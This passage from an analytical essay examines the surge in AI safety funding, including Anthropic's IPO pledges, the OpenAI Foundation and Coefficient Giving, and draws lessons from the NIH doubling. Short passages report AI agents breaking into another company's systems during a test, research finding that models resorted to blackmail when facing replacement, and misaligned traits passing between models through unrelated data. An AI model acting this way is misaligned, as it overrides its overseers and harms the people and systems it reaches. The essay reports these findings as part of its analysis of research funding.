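| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | Funder's plan of 20 to 40 | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate | 2 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | Estimate | 2 |

These add up to $535 million in 2025 and $1.77 billion in 2026, a 3.3-fold rise. Some money may be counted twice, because funders on the list sometimes give through one another.

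The largest estimate is probably too high. Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects it to give $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That leaves about $1 billion for all its other causes, including AI safety and animal welfare. But even if its AI safety grants stayed at $400 million, the total for all seven funders would more than double, to $1.17 billion.

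The other two large estimates are also uncertain. Longview mostly advises wealthy donors, and a few large gifts in the first half of the year may not recur in the second. The OpenAI Foundation's figure covers what it calls AI resilience, which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models.

The total depends heavily on what counts as AI safety. In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to give hospitals, utilities and similar services AI tools, training and technical help for defending themselves against cyberattacks (*OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, The Straits Times, 2026). Counting that sum would raise the 2026 total by more than half, but little of OpenAI's money is likely to pay for research on making AI systems themselves safe.

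Programmes aimed specifically at safety research tend to be much smaller. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for the company's model-training service, to study models that anyone can download. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* calls for proposals on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Astralis and Macroscopic Ventures expect to spend about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million.

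The table also leaves out government spending and AI companies' own safety research, both of which could be large. The American and British governments have AI safety institutes, though Berger says these have struggled to keep staff.

### The Anthropic fortune

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. It sold shares at $83 each, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its founders, its employees and the company have promised shares to charity. The table uses share counts and estimates from Canelakes' *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026), adjusted to the 4 December closing price of $91.88 given in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026).

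| Source of money | Value at $83 ($ billion) | Value on 4 December ($ billion) | When it can be spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | 112 | 124 | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Company's Public Benefit Fund, 5% of its shares | 70 | 78 | No timetable announced |
| Employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts | 66 | 74 | Mostly from spring 2027 |

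Together these holdings were worth about $275 billion on 4 December, roughly 155 times the estimated AI safety grants for 2026. But that ratio compares the holdings' full value with a single year of grants, and most of the wealth may go to other causes.

The founders' pledge is the least certain part. Anthropic's filing for the listing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the seven founders have not decided how much to give each year or who will receive it. But each has already sold about $280 million of shares in the listing, or nearly $2 billion between them, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). If they applied the 80% pledge to that money, they would give about $1.6 billion before tax, close to the whole field's estimated grants for 2026.

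Employees have stronger reasons to follow through. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation scheme. The company adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for each share pledged by newer employees. But many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, as Pollard reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Some will then put them into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that let donors take the tax deduction immediately and choose the recipients later. The law sets no deadline for choosing, so charities may not receive the money until years after it is donated.

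Anthropic controls the Public Benefit Fund and may add another 2% of its shares each time its value rises by half. The company's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people as possible uses, and its main example is helping workers harmed by AI. Anthropic intends to keep its AI safety research in-house. Outside safety researchers therefore have little reason to count on the fund, even though it is one of the largest pools of charitable money in the world.

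### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints OpenAI's board and owns about 26% of the company. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) valued that stake at about $130 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. At the roughly $850 billion valuation investors had given OpenAI earlier in 2026, the stake would be worth about $220 billion. OpenAI's shares are not yet publicly traded, so neither figure is based on a public market price.

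The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. Its website lists AI resilience as one of three initial programmes, alongside life sciences and support for communities. If the estimate of $250 million is right, about a quarter of the year's money will go to AI resilience, and only part of that to AI safety.

The OpenAI Foundation funds a wide range of work. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) described more than $125 million in the foundation's grants for scientific datasets. In October, the foundation gave $50 million to 163 American nonprofits that provide local services, arts and journalism (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

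### How much will reach AI safety?

Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, made the best-known projection in May 2026. She estimated the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and staff at about $370 billion, and assumed that they would give away 10% of it, or $37 billion, a year. If 5% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive another $1.85 billion a year, roughly doubling its estimated 2026 funding. If 20% did, the field would receive another $7.4 billion a year.

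Nobody knows what the share will be. Many of the likely donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give where each dollar does the most good. Its supporters have long funded AI safety, as well as malaria nets and animal welfare. Coefficient Giving has promised some of the future proceeds from its AI and biosecurity investments to malaria nets, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). At least one Anthropic founder reportedly plans to give soon to a government savings scheme for American children.

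A payout of 10% a year may also be optimistic. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes, though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency. David Callahan, editor of Inside Philanthropy, said in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that very rich people often give modestly at first because they are busy. He still expects Anthropic's founders to honour their pledges eventually.

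### A few dozen grantmakers

Donors who want to fund AI safety need someone to find good projects. Julian Hazell, who works at Coefficient Giving, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving's team for funding technical research had three grant investigators in late 2025. The team awarded about $40 million in 2024 and more than $140 million in 2025, when the total came to about $47 million per investigator.

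Hazell's estimate may already be out of date. By mid-2026 Coefficient had about 70 staff working on AI safety, though some presumably did other jobs. The OpenAI Foundation had two staff for a programme that might spend $250 million in its first year.

The NIH can rely on outside review panels, but Coefficient more often finds grants through its own research. That lets it approach promising people who have not applied, but it also means staff time limits how much it can give.

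Some evidence suggests that this limit has been holding back good projects. While the technical team's grants grew 3.5-fold, its headcount tripled, so each person handled only a little more money. Hazell says that the grants' impact per dollar stayed about the same. If so, the team had not been running out of good projects at $40 million, and could fund more of them once it had more people. Tyler John, a former Coefficient grantmaker, recalls good proposals that the organisation rejected or left in a queue because nobody had time to assess them properly. In its review of 2024, Coefficient admitted that it had increased its technical safety spending too slowly, partly because it struggled to hire senior staff.

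Hazell's claim about impact calls for more caution because a funder is judging its own grants, and many of those made in 2025 have had little time to produce results. Most scientists thought well of the NIH doubling, but they also had an interest, since they had received the money.

Critics mostly dispute how Coefficient defines impact. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. She has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Others argue that technical research mainly helps AI companies look responsible. If so, paying for 3.5 times as much of it could be useless or even harmful. A funder's impact per dollar could hold steady by its own standards even if that objection were right.

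Coefficient also seems to miss some of the best opportunities. It has estimated that the projects it recommends to other donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar of its own AI safety giving. It is poorly placed to fund many of these projects itself, for legal or reputational reasons. Hiring more grantmakers would not remove those limits, but independent donors could fund the projects.

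Several funders are trying to spend more without adding staff in proportion. Lightcone Commons is a platform that lets donors use the same evaluators and split the cost of a project. It has already decided its first round of grants. Donors can leave at any time and commit nothing in advance, so joining is easy, but projects have no assurance of a second grant. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* looks for founders to start ambitious new organisations, each of which could spend far more than a typical research project.

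Prizes could in theory need even fewer grantmakers, because a funder pays whoever reaches a target instead of choosing among plans. In 1996 the Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a private crewed spacecraft, and 26 teams spent a total of more than $100 million trying to win it. But AI safety has few goals as easy to check as whether a craft has reached space, and a badly chosen goal could reward work that only looks like progress.

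### Dependence on one funder

Coefficient Giving provided about 75% of the 2025 grants in the table above. The compilation's estimates imply that its share would fall to 56% in 2026, or lower if the estimate for Coefficient is too high. Individual organisations can depend on Coefficient more than the field as a whole does. Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours wrote in January 2025 that many received around 80% of their budgets from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, through Coefficient.

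When one funder changes its mind, a whole type of work can therefore lose most of its money. Todd noted that Good Ventures had recently stopped supporting many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems could have feelings, and several organisations linked to the rationalist community, an online movement that was among the first to worry about advanced AI. Good Ventures may have been right each time, but the groups it dropped still had few other places to apply, much as an academic biologist has few alternatives to the NIH.

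Coefficient acknowledges the problem and has asked other funders to enter the field and correct its blind spots. Transformer, which reported this, discloses that Coefficient is its main funder, so Coefficient's influence extends to the press that covers it.

New donors from Anthropic would reduce the field's dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna but may not bring very different views. Many share friends and assumptions with the people who already run the field, and some may ask Coefficient where to give. They also own part of a company that safety researchers are supposed to scrutinise. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and says it has turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, does accept money from AI companies.

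Coefficient's money can help researchers avoid some of that conflict. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test, and OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI systems. Coefficient had granted it $36.6 million the previous November, so Redwood did not have to rely on OpenAI as its main source of income. But that grant was equal to about 9% of Coefficient's published AI safety giving for 2025, so few organisations can expect similar support.

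### Dependence on AI share prices

The promised money rises and falls with the value of the AI companies. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day. Five days later they had fallen as low as $75.61, according to Faridi (2026), *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*. On 4 December they rose 11%. Each $1 change in the share price changes the value of the Anthropic holdings by about $3 billion, so the 4 December rise added about $27 billion, about 15 times the estimated AI safety grants for all of 2026.

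These swings matter little to a charity until someone sells the shares, but a lasting fall would matter a lot. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked people with relevant experience how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent said that Claude put the chance at 10%, but that their own guess would have been higher. Chen suspects that such a fall would also affect existing donors, including Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the investor who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

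If the owners of the Anthropic holdings gave away 10% a year, and 5% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.4 billion a year at the 4 December price. If the price fell by 80%, the holdings would still be worth about $55 billion, but the field would receive only about $275 million a year. Organisations that had expanded to use the larger sum would then face a far deeper cut than the NIH's laboratories did after 2003.

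The damage a crash would do to safety itself is less clear. TNW argues that money for checking AI systems would shrink just when the case for checking them grew stronger. One of Chen's respondents suggested that the money might be worth less after a crash anyway, presumably because advanced AI would be further off. Either could be right, depending on the cause of the crash. The field would have more time if AI progress had stalled, but not if a price war or a serious accident had ruined investors while the technology kept improving.

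### The FTX Future Fund

AI safety has already gained and lost one large source of money. In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent supporter of effective altruism, launched the Future Fund. By that summer it had committed more than $130 million to AI safety and other causes. FTX collapsed in November amid fraud for which Bankman-Fried was later sentenced to 25 years in prison. The fund's staff resigned, promised grants went unpaid, and some charities had to return money.

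One participant in a 2026 online discussion recalled that the fund had roughly doubled the money available for AI safety. People left their jobs to start organisations, but a few months later funding was back at its old level, with more people competing for it. The participant guessed, without much confidence, that hundreds had made career sacrifices they would not have made otherwise.

One important difference, according to Jeff Kaufman, who works on biosecurity and wrote an early analysis of the Anthropic money, is that charities should be able to keep donations they have received even if the company later fails, because its employees earned their shares legitimately. A fall in the share price can reduce only what donors have not yet given, which for now is nearly all of the money. A charity that hires staff because of a revocable pledge has no legal claim if the donation never arrives.

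## Which of these effects should AI safety expect?

AI safety probably already has more newly trained researchers than junior jobs, and competition for places is fierce. The field can avoid a crash in new grants more easily than the NIH could, because private funders can save money from one year to the next. It should also expect layoffs at organisations that grew quickly, some drift towards uncontroversial projects, and much newly funded work that is only loosely related to safety.

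For each effect, the table gives a forecast and an observation that would count against the forecast. The thresholds are judgement calls, but people could check whether they are met.

| Effect | Forecast for AI safety | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in new grants | Avoidable if budgets level off, severe if AI share prices collapse | A large funder keeps its budget level, and its new awards still fall by more than a third |
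| Surplus of trainees | Very likely, and probably under way | At least 70% of the people who finish fellowships in 2026 have paid safety jobs by the end of 2027 |
| Hypercompetition | Strong for newcomers, weaker for established groups | Fellowships' acceptance rates rise two years running while mentors' ratings of fellows hold steady |
| Safer projects | Moderate drift towards work that is easy to explain and acceptable to AI companies | Groups that want binding limits on AI companies grow as fast as the rest of the field |
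| Strained institutions | Layoffs in a downturn, but little lasting debt | Major funders cut back, and few organisations lose more than a tenth of their staff |
| Relabelling | Likely, and hard to measure | An audit finds that fewer than one in twenty newly funded projects has little to do with safety |

### New grants after the money levels off

A private funder that paid for grants in yearly instalments, as the NIH mostly does, would also have less money for new grants once its budget stopped growing. Suppose it makes only two-year, $1 million grants and pays half of each grant per year. Its budget has long been $400 million, then rises to $1 billion and stays there.

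| Year | Budget ($ million) | Owed on last year's grants | Left for new grants | Number of new grants | Number if paid in full at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 400 | 200 | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Surge | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| One year later | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Two years later | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 1,600 | 1,000 |

A year after the surge, the funder makes no more new grants than it did before, although its budget is two and a half times as large. The number of new grants then swings between 400 and 1,600 indefinitely. In the equation that Larson and colleagues applied to the NIH, shorter grants produce smaller swings for a given change in the budget. But the budget in this example rises by 150% in one year, while the NIH's rose by no more than 17% in any year of the doubling.

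The funder could avoid the fall by spending $700 million for one year before increasing to $1 billion. It would then have $500 million for new grants every year from the start of the increase. It could also commit the full amount of each grant up front, as in the last column, which removes the mechanism.

A cut would do more damage than a plateau. If the budget dropped back to $400 million after the surge year, a funder paying in instalments would owe $800 million and could pay only half of it. A funder that had paid in full would make 60% fewer new grants, but its existing grantees would keep their money. This difference mattered to grantees who were still owed money when the FTX Future Fund collapsed.

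Saving helps only if the savings hold their value. A donor's reserve of AI company shares will shrink just when grantees need it, whereas cash set aside during the boom could keep funding steady through several bad years.

One surge in public funding for AI safety has already paused after its first round. In February 2026, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a £27 million UK government fund for AI alignment research, along with its first 60 grants and plans for a second round. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) expected to reopen applications that summer, according to its *Our priority research areas*. It later wrote on the fund's site, *The Alignment Project*, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers who had spent the spring preparing proposals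 were left without a second round to enter, though the delay may have had nothing to do with the fund's earlier commitments.

### More fellows than jobs

Biomedicine ended up with too many trainees because laboratories relied on their cheap labor, their training took years, and funding stopped growing before they finished. AI safety mostly trains people in research fellowships that last a few months. The best documented is MATS, which matches about 120 fellows per cohort with about 100 mentors. It has grown from 15 fellows to 175 and plans to grow tenfold again, according to the podcast BlueDot Stories. In 2026 MATS began running three cohorts a year.

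*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the most detailed recent count of the field, puts it at the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. Yet *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of what people in the field have published about hiring, estimates that about 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish fellowships in 2026 alone. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because some people do several fellowships and the count of workers leaves out many academics and others whose employers don't call themselves AI safety organisations.

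The model of openings that Freeman and Van Reenen applied to scientists suggests how sharply openings in AI safety could fall if growth stopped. The field grew by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025. If it does so again, from 1,100 people to 1,540, and 10% of the original group leave, it will have 550 openings, or about one for every four fellows. If growth stops the following year and 10% leave again, the field will need only 154 people to replace them, or about one for every 13 to 16 fellows. Nobody knows the true rate of leaving, but the drop would be large at any plausible rate.

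So far, many fellows seem to have found work. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, though MATS is prestigious and other programmes may do worse. That figure also includes people without secure jobs. MATS followed 36 fellows who stayed on for extra months after its spring 2024 programme. By December, 22 were working full-time on AI safety and six had found no job. Twelve were doing independent research, which usually means living on grants, and two worked at technical safety organisations. A 2025 survey of alumni gave better results, but participation was voluntary, and MATS (2026) treats it as an upper bound.

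AI safety organisations advertise few openings for beginners. The *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) found 69 open posts at eight organisations in June. Only 6% of them, about four posts, were clearly open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. The sample is small, most of the other titles didn't indicate seniority, and organisations fill many jobs without advertising them.

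Employers gave a reason for this when MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Experienced researchers can supervise only a few juniors well, so organisations prefer to hire people who need little supervision. The field can therefore be short of senior staff while having too many junior ones. More fellowships of the usual kind would worsen this mismatch, because they produce the people employers are least able to take on.

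Many researchers are evidently willing to supervise someone for ten or twelve weeks, so the shortage of supervisors is not absolute. MATS accepted only 27% of applicants to mentor in its winter 2026 programme, and mentor applications have been growing 2.2-fold a year, according to *AI safety undervalues founders*, by Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS. But employing a beginner for several years is a much bigger commitment, and some of the rejected applicants may not be good enough to lead research. Kidd estimates that applications from fellows are growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers grows only 1.25-fold.

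The field also lacks people who can run organisations. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that research managers and heads of operations are particularly hard to find. A good head of operations may let an organisation hire several more researchers, but fellowships select mainly for research skill. In autumn 2026, MATS added a track for founders and people who build up the field, which may help a little.

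Short training makes a surplus easier to correct. A fellowship that halves its intake will turn out half as many people within months, whereas a university that admits fewer doctoral students won't produce fewer graduates for six or seven years. Funders also pay for most fellowships directly, so they can control the numbers, which the NIH could not do when it paid for students through research grants. But short programmes can also expand much faster than jobs do, and cutting the intake doesn't reduce the number of people who have already changed careers.

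Repeated fellowships could eventually become AI safety's version of the long postdoc. Among 647 alumni of nine programmes, 11% had gone on to another fellowship. That share is not alarming, because some people reasonably need six months to change fields. A rising share would suggest fellows were waiting for jobs.

AI companies offer fellows an alternative source of jobs that biology graduates in 2010 mostly lacked. Fellows who can train and test AI models have skills that employers will pay for, so mass unemployment like physicists faced in 1971 is unlikely. However, companies told MATS that they mostly have existing engineers build safety measures into their products. Company hiring and charitable donations also depend on the same share prices, so both could shrink together. And funders who hoped to make AI safer would gain little if a fellow took a job making it more powerful.

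### How much harm does the competition do?

The acceptance rate at MATS fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. For summer 2026, MATS made offers to 126 of 2,203 applicants (5.7%), according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and several take fewer people than they have room for, so money is not the only limit.

Low acceptance rates don't necessarily mean much wasted effort. MATS estimates that its first application takes one to two hours. At two hours each, the 2,203 applicants spent a combined 35 hours per place, less than a week's work for a fellowship that lasts about three months. Later stages took more time, since mentors invited 519 applicants to a work test, an interview or something similar. The total is still probably much smaller, relative to the value of the award, than the effort scientists put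 into applying for NIH grants. Short applications also help explain why the rates are so low, because a person with a 2% chance loses little by trying.

The selection itself is more worrying. MATS found that, across three cohorts, applications explained between 8% and 34% of the differences in the ratings that mentors later gave fellows. A coding test that predicted who got in had no relationship with the ratings. The study compared only people who had been admitted, so applications may be better at separating strong candidates from weak ones across the whole pool. But a programme that rejects 17 of every 18 applicants on this evidence will turn away some very good people.

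Rejected applicants then try other programmes, which have to assess them again. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) recommends that organisations at least point them towards other options. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that programmes share details of strong candidates they had no room for, and that other programmes invite some of them straight to interview.

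Candidates for AI safety jobs compete in large part for recommendations. The people MATS interviewed trusted direct experience of working with a candidate, or praise from a colleague they knew, more than publications. This makes sense when a bad hire takes up a senior researcher's time, and it saves everyone from writing and reviewing proposals. It also favours people who already live in the right cities and know the right researchers.

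There is less evidence about grants. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions for its 60 awards, a success rate of at most 7.5%, compared with 13% at the NIH in 2025. It limited the burden by asking only 101 applicants for full proposals, which outside experts and a moderation board reviewed. Established organisations may find it easier to get funding, since Coefficient Giving often seeks out the groups it funds. If new donors run open competitions instead, applicants could face competition more like that at the NIH.

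Rising costs per person could keep competition intense even as budgets grow. For its winter 2027 programme, MATS raised the monthly stipend from $5,000 to $6,400 and the maximum monthly computing budget for technical projects from $8,000 to $16,000. Maximum monthly support for a technical fellow therefore rose by 72%, excluding housing, meals and travel. The extra computing may well make fellows more productive, and many may not spend the full amount, but larger awards leave money for fewer people, as they did during the NIH doubling.

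### Which projects look safe to a funder?

Most AI safety grants, unlike the NIH's, don't depend on a panel's average score. A single enthusiastic grantmaker can fund a strange idea that would have divided reviewers, so AI safety research will probably be more unconventional than biomedical research.

AI safety has so few funders that a project that makes one of them uncomfortable may not find another. The foundation of Coefficient Giving's main donors, for example, cannot legally pay for election campaigns and has limited room to support lobbying. Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund looks for projects whose benefits it can explain to a wide range of donors. These constraints are reasonable for each funder, but together they disadvantage political campaigns and abstract theory. A surge of money from donors with similar constraints would not fix this.

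Short fellowships also encourage quick projects, since a fellow who needs a job in three months has good reason to choose one that will produce a clear result by then. Physics had a similar problem in the 1950s, when Berkeley's department wanted topics it could divide into dissertations. In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, one critic complained that MATS had replaced nearly all its mentors working on the real technical problems with mentors working on easy but useless ones. Kidd describes the same change as a shift from theory towards experiments, and welcomes it.

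Admissions figures don't suggest that MATS is strongly biased against theory. In summer 2026, it made offers to 5.2% of applicants interested in theory and 6.4% of those interested in experimental work. Applicants could choose more than one track, though, so some of those interested in theory may have ended up doing experiments.

MATS found in its interviews that employers mostly want researchers who can quickly carry out experiments on established research programmes, which favours more cautious work. Most of the technical organisations expected people who open up new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, partly because AI would do more of the routine work. If they hire on that expectation, the job market may correct some of this caution on its own.

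It is harder to tell whether funding favours work that AI companies like. Companies pay for some of the research. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the British fund, and an industry-backed fund helps fund FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit. Much of the promised money also belongs to Anthropic's founders and employees.

Company money has not prevented embarrassing or unpredictable results. Researchers on Anthropic's fellowship found that models from several companies resorted to blackmail and other harmful behaviour when they faced replacement or a conflict over goals. Others showed that a model can pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to them. A model with a preference for owls generated number sequences, and a second model trained on them picked up the preference. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, even after rigorous filtering, as long as both models started from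 the same base.

However, a company can publish such findings and keep building models, because the findings describe problems that more technical research might solve. A campaign for a legal halt to AI development threatens the business directly. Whether the new donors fund such campaigns is therefore a much better test of their independence than whether they fund studies of bad behaviour by AI models. Groups that want a halt could still be poor investments, so the test should also consider whether donors fund moderate organisations that favour binding regulation.

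### Growing on short grants

After the NIH doubling, some universities were left with debts on buildings they couldn't fill. AI safety organisations are unlikely to have this problem, because they can usually rent the offices and computing power they need. But almost all their salaries are paid from soft money, and most have no income from tuition or patient care to fall back on.

FAR.AI shows how quickly a successful group can expand. It received commitments of more than $30 million in 2025 and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 in about a year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). It also planned a new policy research team, more workshops and a fellowship for at least 20 people a year. It named five main supporters, so it should cope better than most groups if one leaves, but a fall in AI share prices could affect several at once.

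Growth also makes reserves run out sooner. A group with $6 million in the bank and costs of $6 million a year can survive for a year without income. If it doubles its staff without adding to the reserve, it can last six months, about as long as it might take to win a new grant. Reserves would therefore be a better guide to the danger than headcount. American nonprofits report their assets in tax filings, but usually too late to show what has happened during a surge.

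Management may be the weaker point. Small organisations run on improvised procedures and personal trust, which stop working well as the organisations grow. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, candidates for senior operations jobs tend to have experience or a commitment to the field's goals, but rarely both. Researchers sometimes take over as directors out of duty, for little extra pay or status.

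Kidd complains that funders have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of new organisations. The field may have missed out on useful research as a result. Many groups are therefore entering the surge with small payrolls, which are easier to support in a bad year, but with few people who have managed a large organisation.

If funding falls, these groups can shrink within months. Universities could not shed their buildings that quickly, so the damage should end sooner than it did in biomedicine. But more of it will fall on employees, who may have moved to an expensive city for a job backed by a two-year grant. A research team that breaks up may also be hard to reassemble.

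### What counts as safety?

AI safety has the same vague boundaries that made relabelling easy in nanotechnology, and neighbouring fields already do similar work. Methods for making a model follow instructions or resist attempts to trick it can reduce serious dangers, but they also improve ordinary commercial products.

It is already unclear who counts as an AI safety researcher. The count of the field's workforce included 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, but a researcher there replied that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was specifically about the risks of advanced AI. Another academic thought undercounting was the larger error, because many people do safety research without using the label.

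Those unlabelled researchers make growth harder to measure. They had little reason to call their work AI safety when there was little money for it, and now they have more. Future counts could therefore show rapid growth even if nobody changes what they work on. Some of the relabelling would be accurate, since the work was about safety all along.

There is little direct evidence so far of people using the AI safety label for unrelated work. The closest is a dispute over start-ups, again in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*. The critic who worried about falling standards at MATS predicted that young founders would mostly create vaguely "safety-adjacent" training tasks and sell them to AI companies, which could use them to make models more capable. Kidd knew of only two such companies from the AI safety community, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted safety, but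 the critic expected many more such companies within a year or two. Kidd and the critic were both relying on their own knowledge of the field.

Nanotechnology's experience suggests a more serious danger, that newcomers crowd out the question the field began with. For AI safety, that question is roughly whether people can keep control of systems much more capable than themselves. The critic claimed that half the fellows at the end of a MATS programme could not explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd thinks this is false, but agrees that fellows now spend more time on experiments and less on the wider strategy.

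Mentors' average rating of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four successive cohorts, so there is no sign that growth lowered the quality mentors were looking for. But many mentors care mainly about how well a fellow runs experiments, so their ratings could stay the same even if fellows' interest in the original problem faded. MATS could easily test for this by asking each cohort the same questions about that interest.

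Experienced grantmakers examine individual projects and know the field, so they should catch more relabelling than the agencies behind the nanotechnology initiative did. New donors may find it harder. A fund with a broad purpose such as "AI resilience" can also pay for ordinary cybersecurity without anyone misdescribing the work, as the OpenAI Foundation's plans show. A few people with no stake in the results could run an audit of AI safety grants like the one that caught mislabelled nanotechnology projects.

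### When AI does part of the work

None of the earlier surges happened while AI was becoming able to do trainees' jobs. Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS that their work had "completely changed" within three years. They increasingly have AI agents build whole software features. Experienced engineers get more out of these tools because they notice and correct bad designs, while beginners often accept code that someone later has to rewrite. Employers expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years.

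That makes a surplus of fellows more likely, since the jobs they are training for may shrink even while funding grows. It could also make the end of a surge less painful. If funders spend much of the new money on computing, they will draw fewer people into the field, and they can cut a computing budget without ending anyone's career. MATS already gives technical fellows a computing budget of up to two and a half times their living stipend.

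AI also makes applications easier to write, which will tend to increase their number. MATS used language models to screen its 2,203 applicants and score the ones who passed. Other programmes are more sceptical and use such tools only to reject obviously unsuitable applicants, if they use them at all. If AI lets funders review applications as easily as applicants can write them, the volume need not overwhelm funders, but it may become harder to tell who can actually do the work.

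Organisations already lack experienced researchers, and those that stop hiring beginners will have fewer of them later. A similar mistake in biomedicine took about ten years to become apparent, and AI safety may not have that long to correct one. If AI systems can do most of the research before today's fellows become senior, demand for human researchers may never recover as it eventually did for postdocs.

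## Should AI safety funders spend quickly or spread the money out?

Growing a field gradually is usually cheaper, but it delays the research. In AI safety, a delay of a few years could do far more harm than hurried hiring. Funders can avoid part of this trade-off by committing money early and letting organisations hire at a pace they can manage.

### Why small steps cost less

Freeman and Van Reenen base their case for gradual growth on adjustment costs, the costs of changing size, such as recruiting and training staff, buying equipment and disrupting existing work. They assume that these costs rise faster than the size of the change. Building five laboratories at once, they suggest, is probably more than five times as disruptive as building one. Economists often represent this with a quadratic cost:

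C = c × n²

Suppose adding n researchers to a field in one year costs cn² on top of their pay, where c measures how hard it is to absorb them. If adding 100 researchers in a year costs $2 million, or $20,000 each, then adding 500 in one year costs 25 times as much, or $50 million. Adding 100 a year for five years brings in the same number for $10 million.

The factor of five comes from the formula's assumption that adjustment costs rise with the square of the change, not from data. Freeman and Van Reenen cite studies, mostly of companies, that found substantial adjustment costs in research. But costs can be substantial without rising in that way, and Freeman and Van Reenen did not estimate them for the NIH.

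Freeman and Van Reenen add in a note that a sudden expansion is cheaper than a gradual one if it mostly involves fixed costs that can't be recovered. For example, an organisation might have to spend $5 million on new offices and management whenever it expands, whether by 100 people or 500. It would spend $25 million on them if it added 500 people in five steps, but only $5 million if it added them all at once. Freeman and Van Reenen think this is unlikely to describe a whole field. It may well describe a single organisation deciding whether to move offices once or twice.

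In the same note, they say that their analysis ignores most benefits of getting results early, such as discoveries that make later research more productive. They argue that these benefits must eventually diminish, so rising adjustment costs will still limit how fast a field should grow. This argument shows that a field can grow too fast, but not that it should grow slowly. In their article for Issues in Science and Technology, they accept that sharp increases are sometimes better, but don't say when.

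### When haste is worth the price

The example can be extended to include the cost of delay. Let v be the value of a researcher's work in a year, minus the cost of employing them. Over five years, the net gain from a hiring plan is:

v × (researcher-years worked) − adjustment costs

The table compares three ways of adding 500 researchers, assuming that each cohort starts at the beginning of a year and nobody leaves.

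| Hiring plan | Adjustment cost ($ million) | Researcher-years | Net gain if v = $10,000 ($ million) | Net gain if v = $50,000 ($ million) | Net gain if v = $150,000 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 in one year | 50 | 2,500 | −25 | 75 | 325 |
| 250 a year for two years | 25 | 2,250 | −2.5 | 87.5 | 312.5 |
| 100 a year for five years | 10 | 1,500 | 5 | 65 | 215 |

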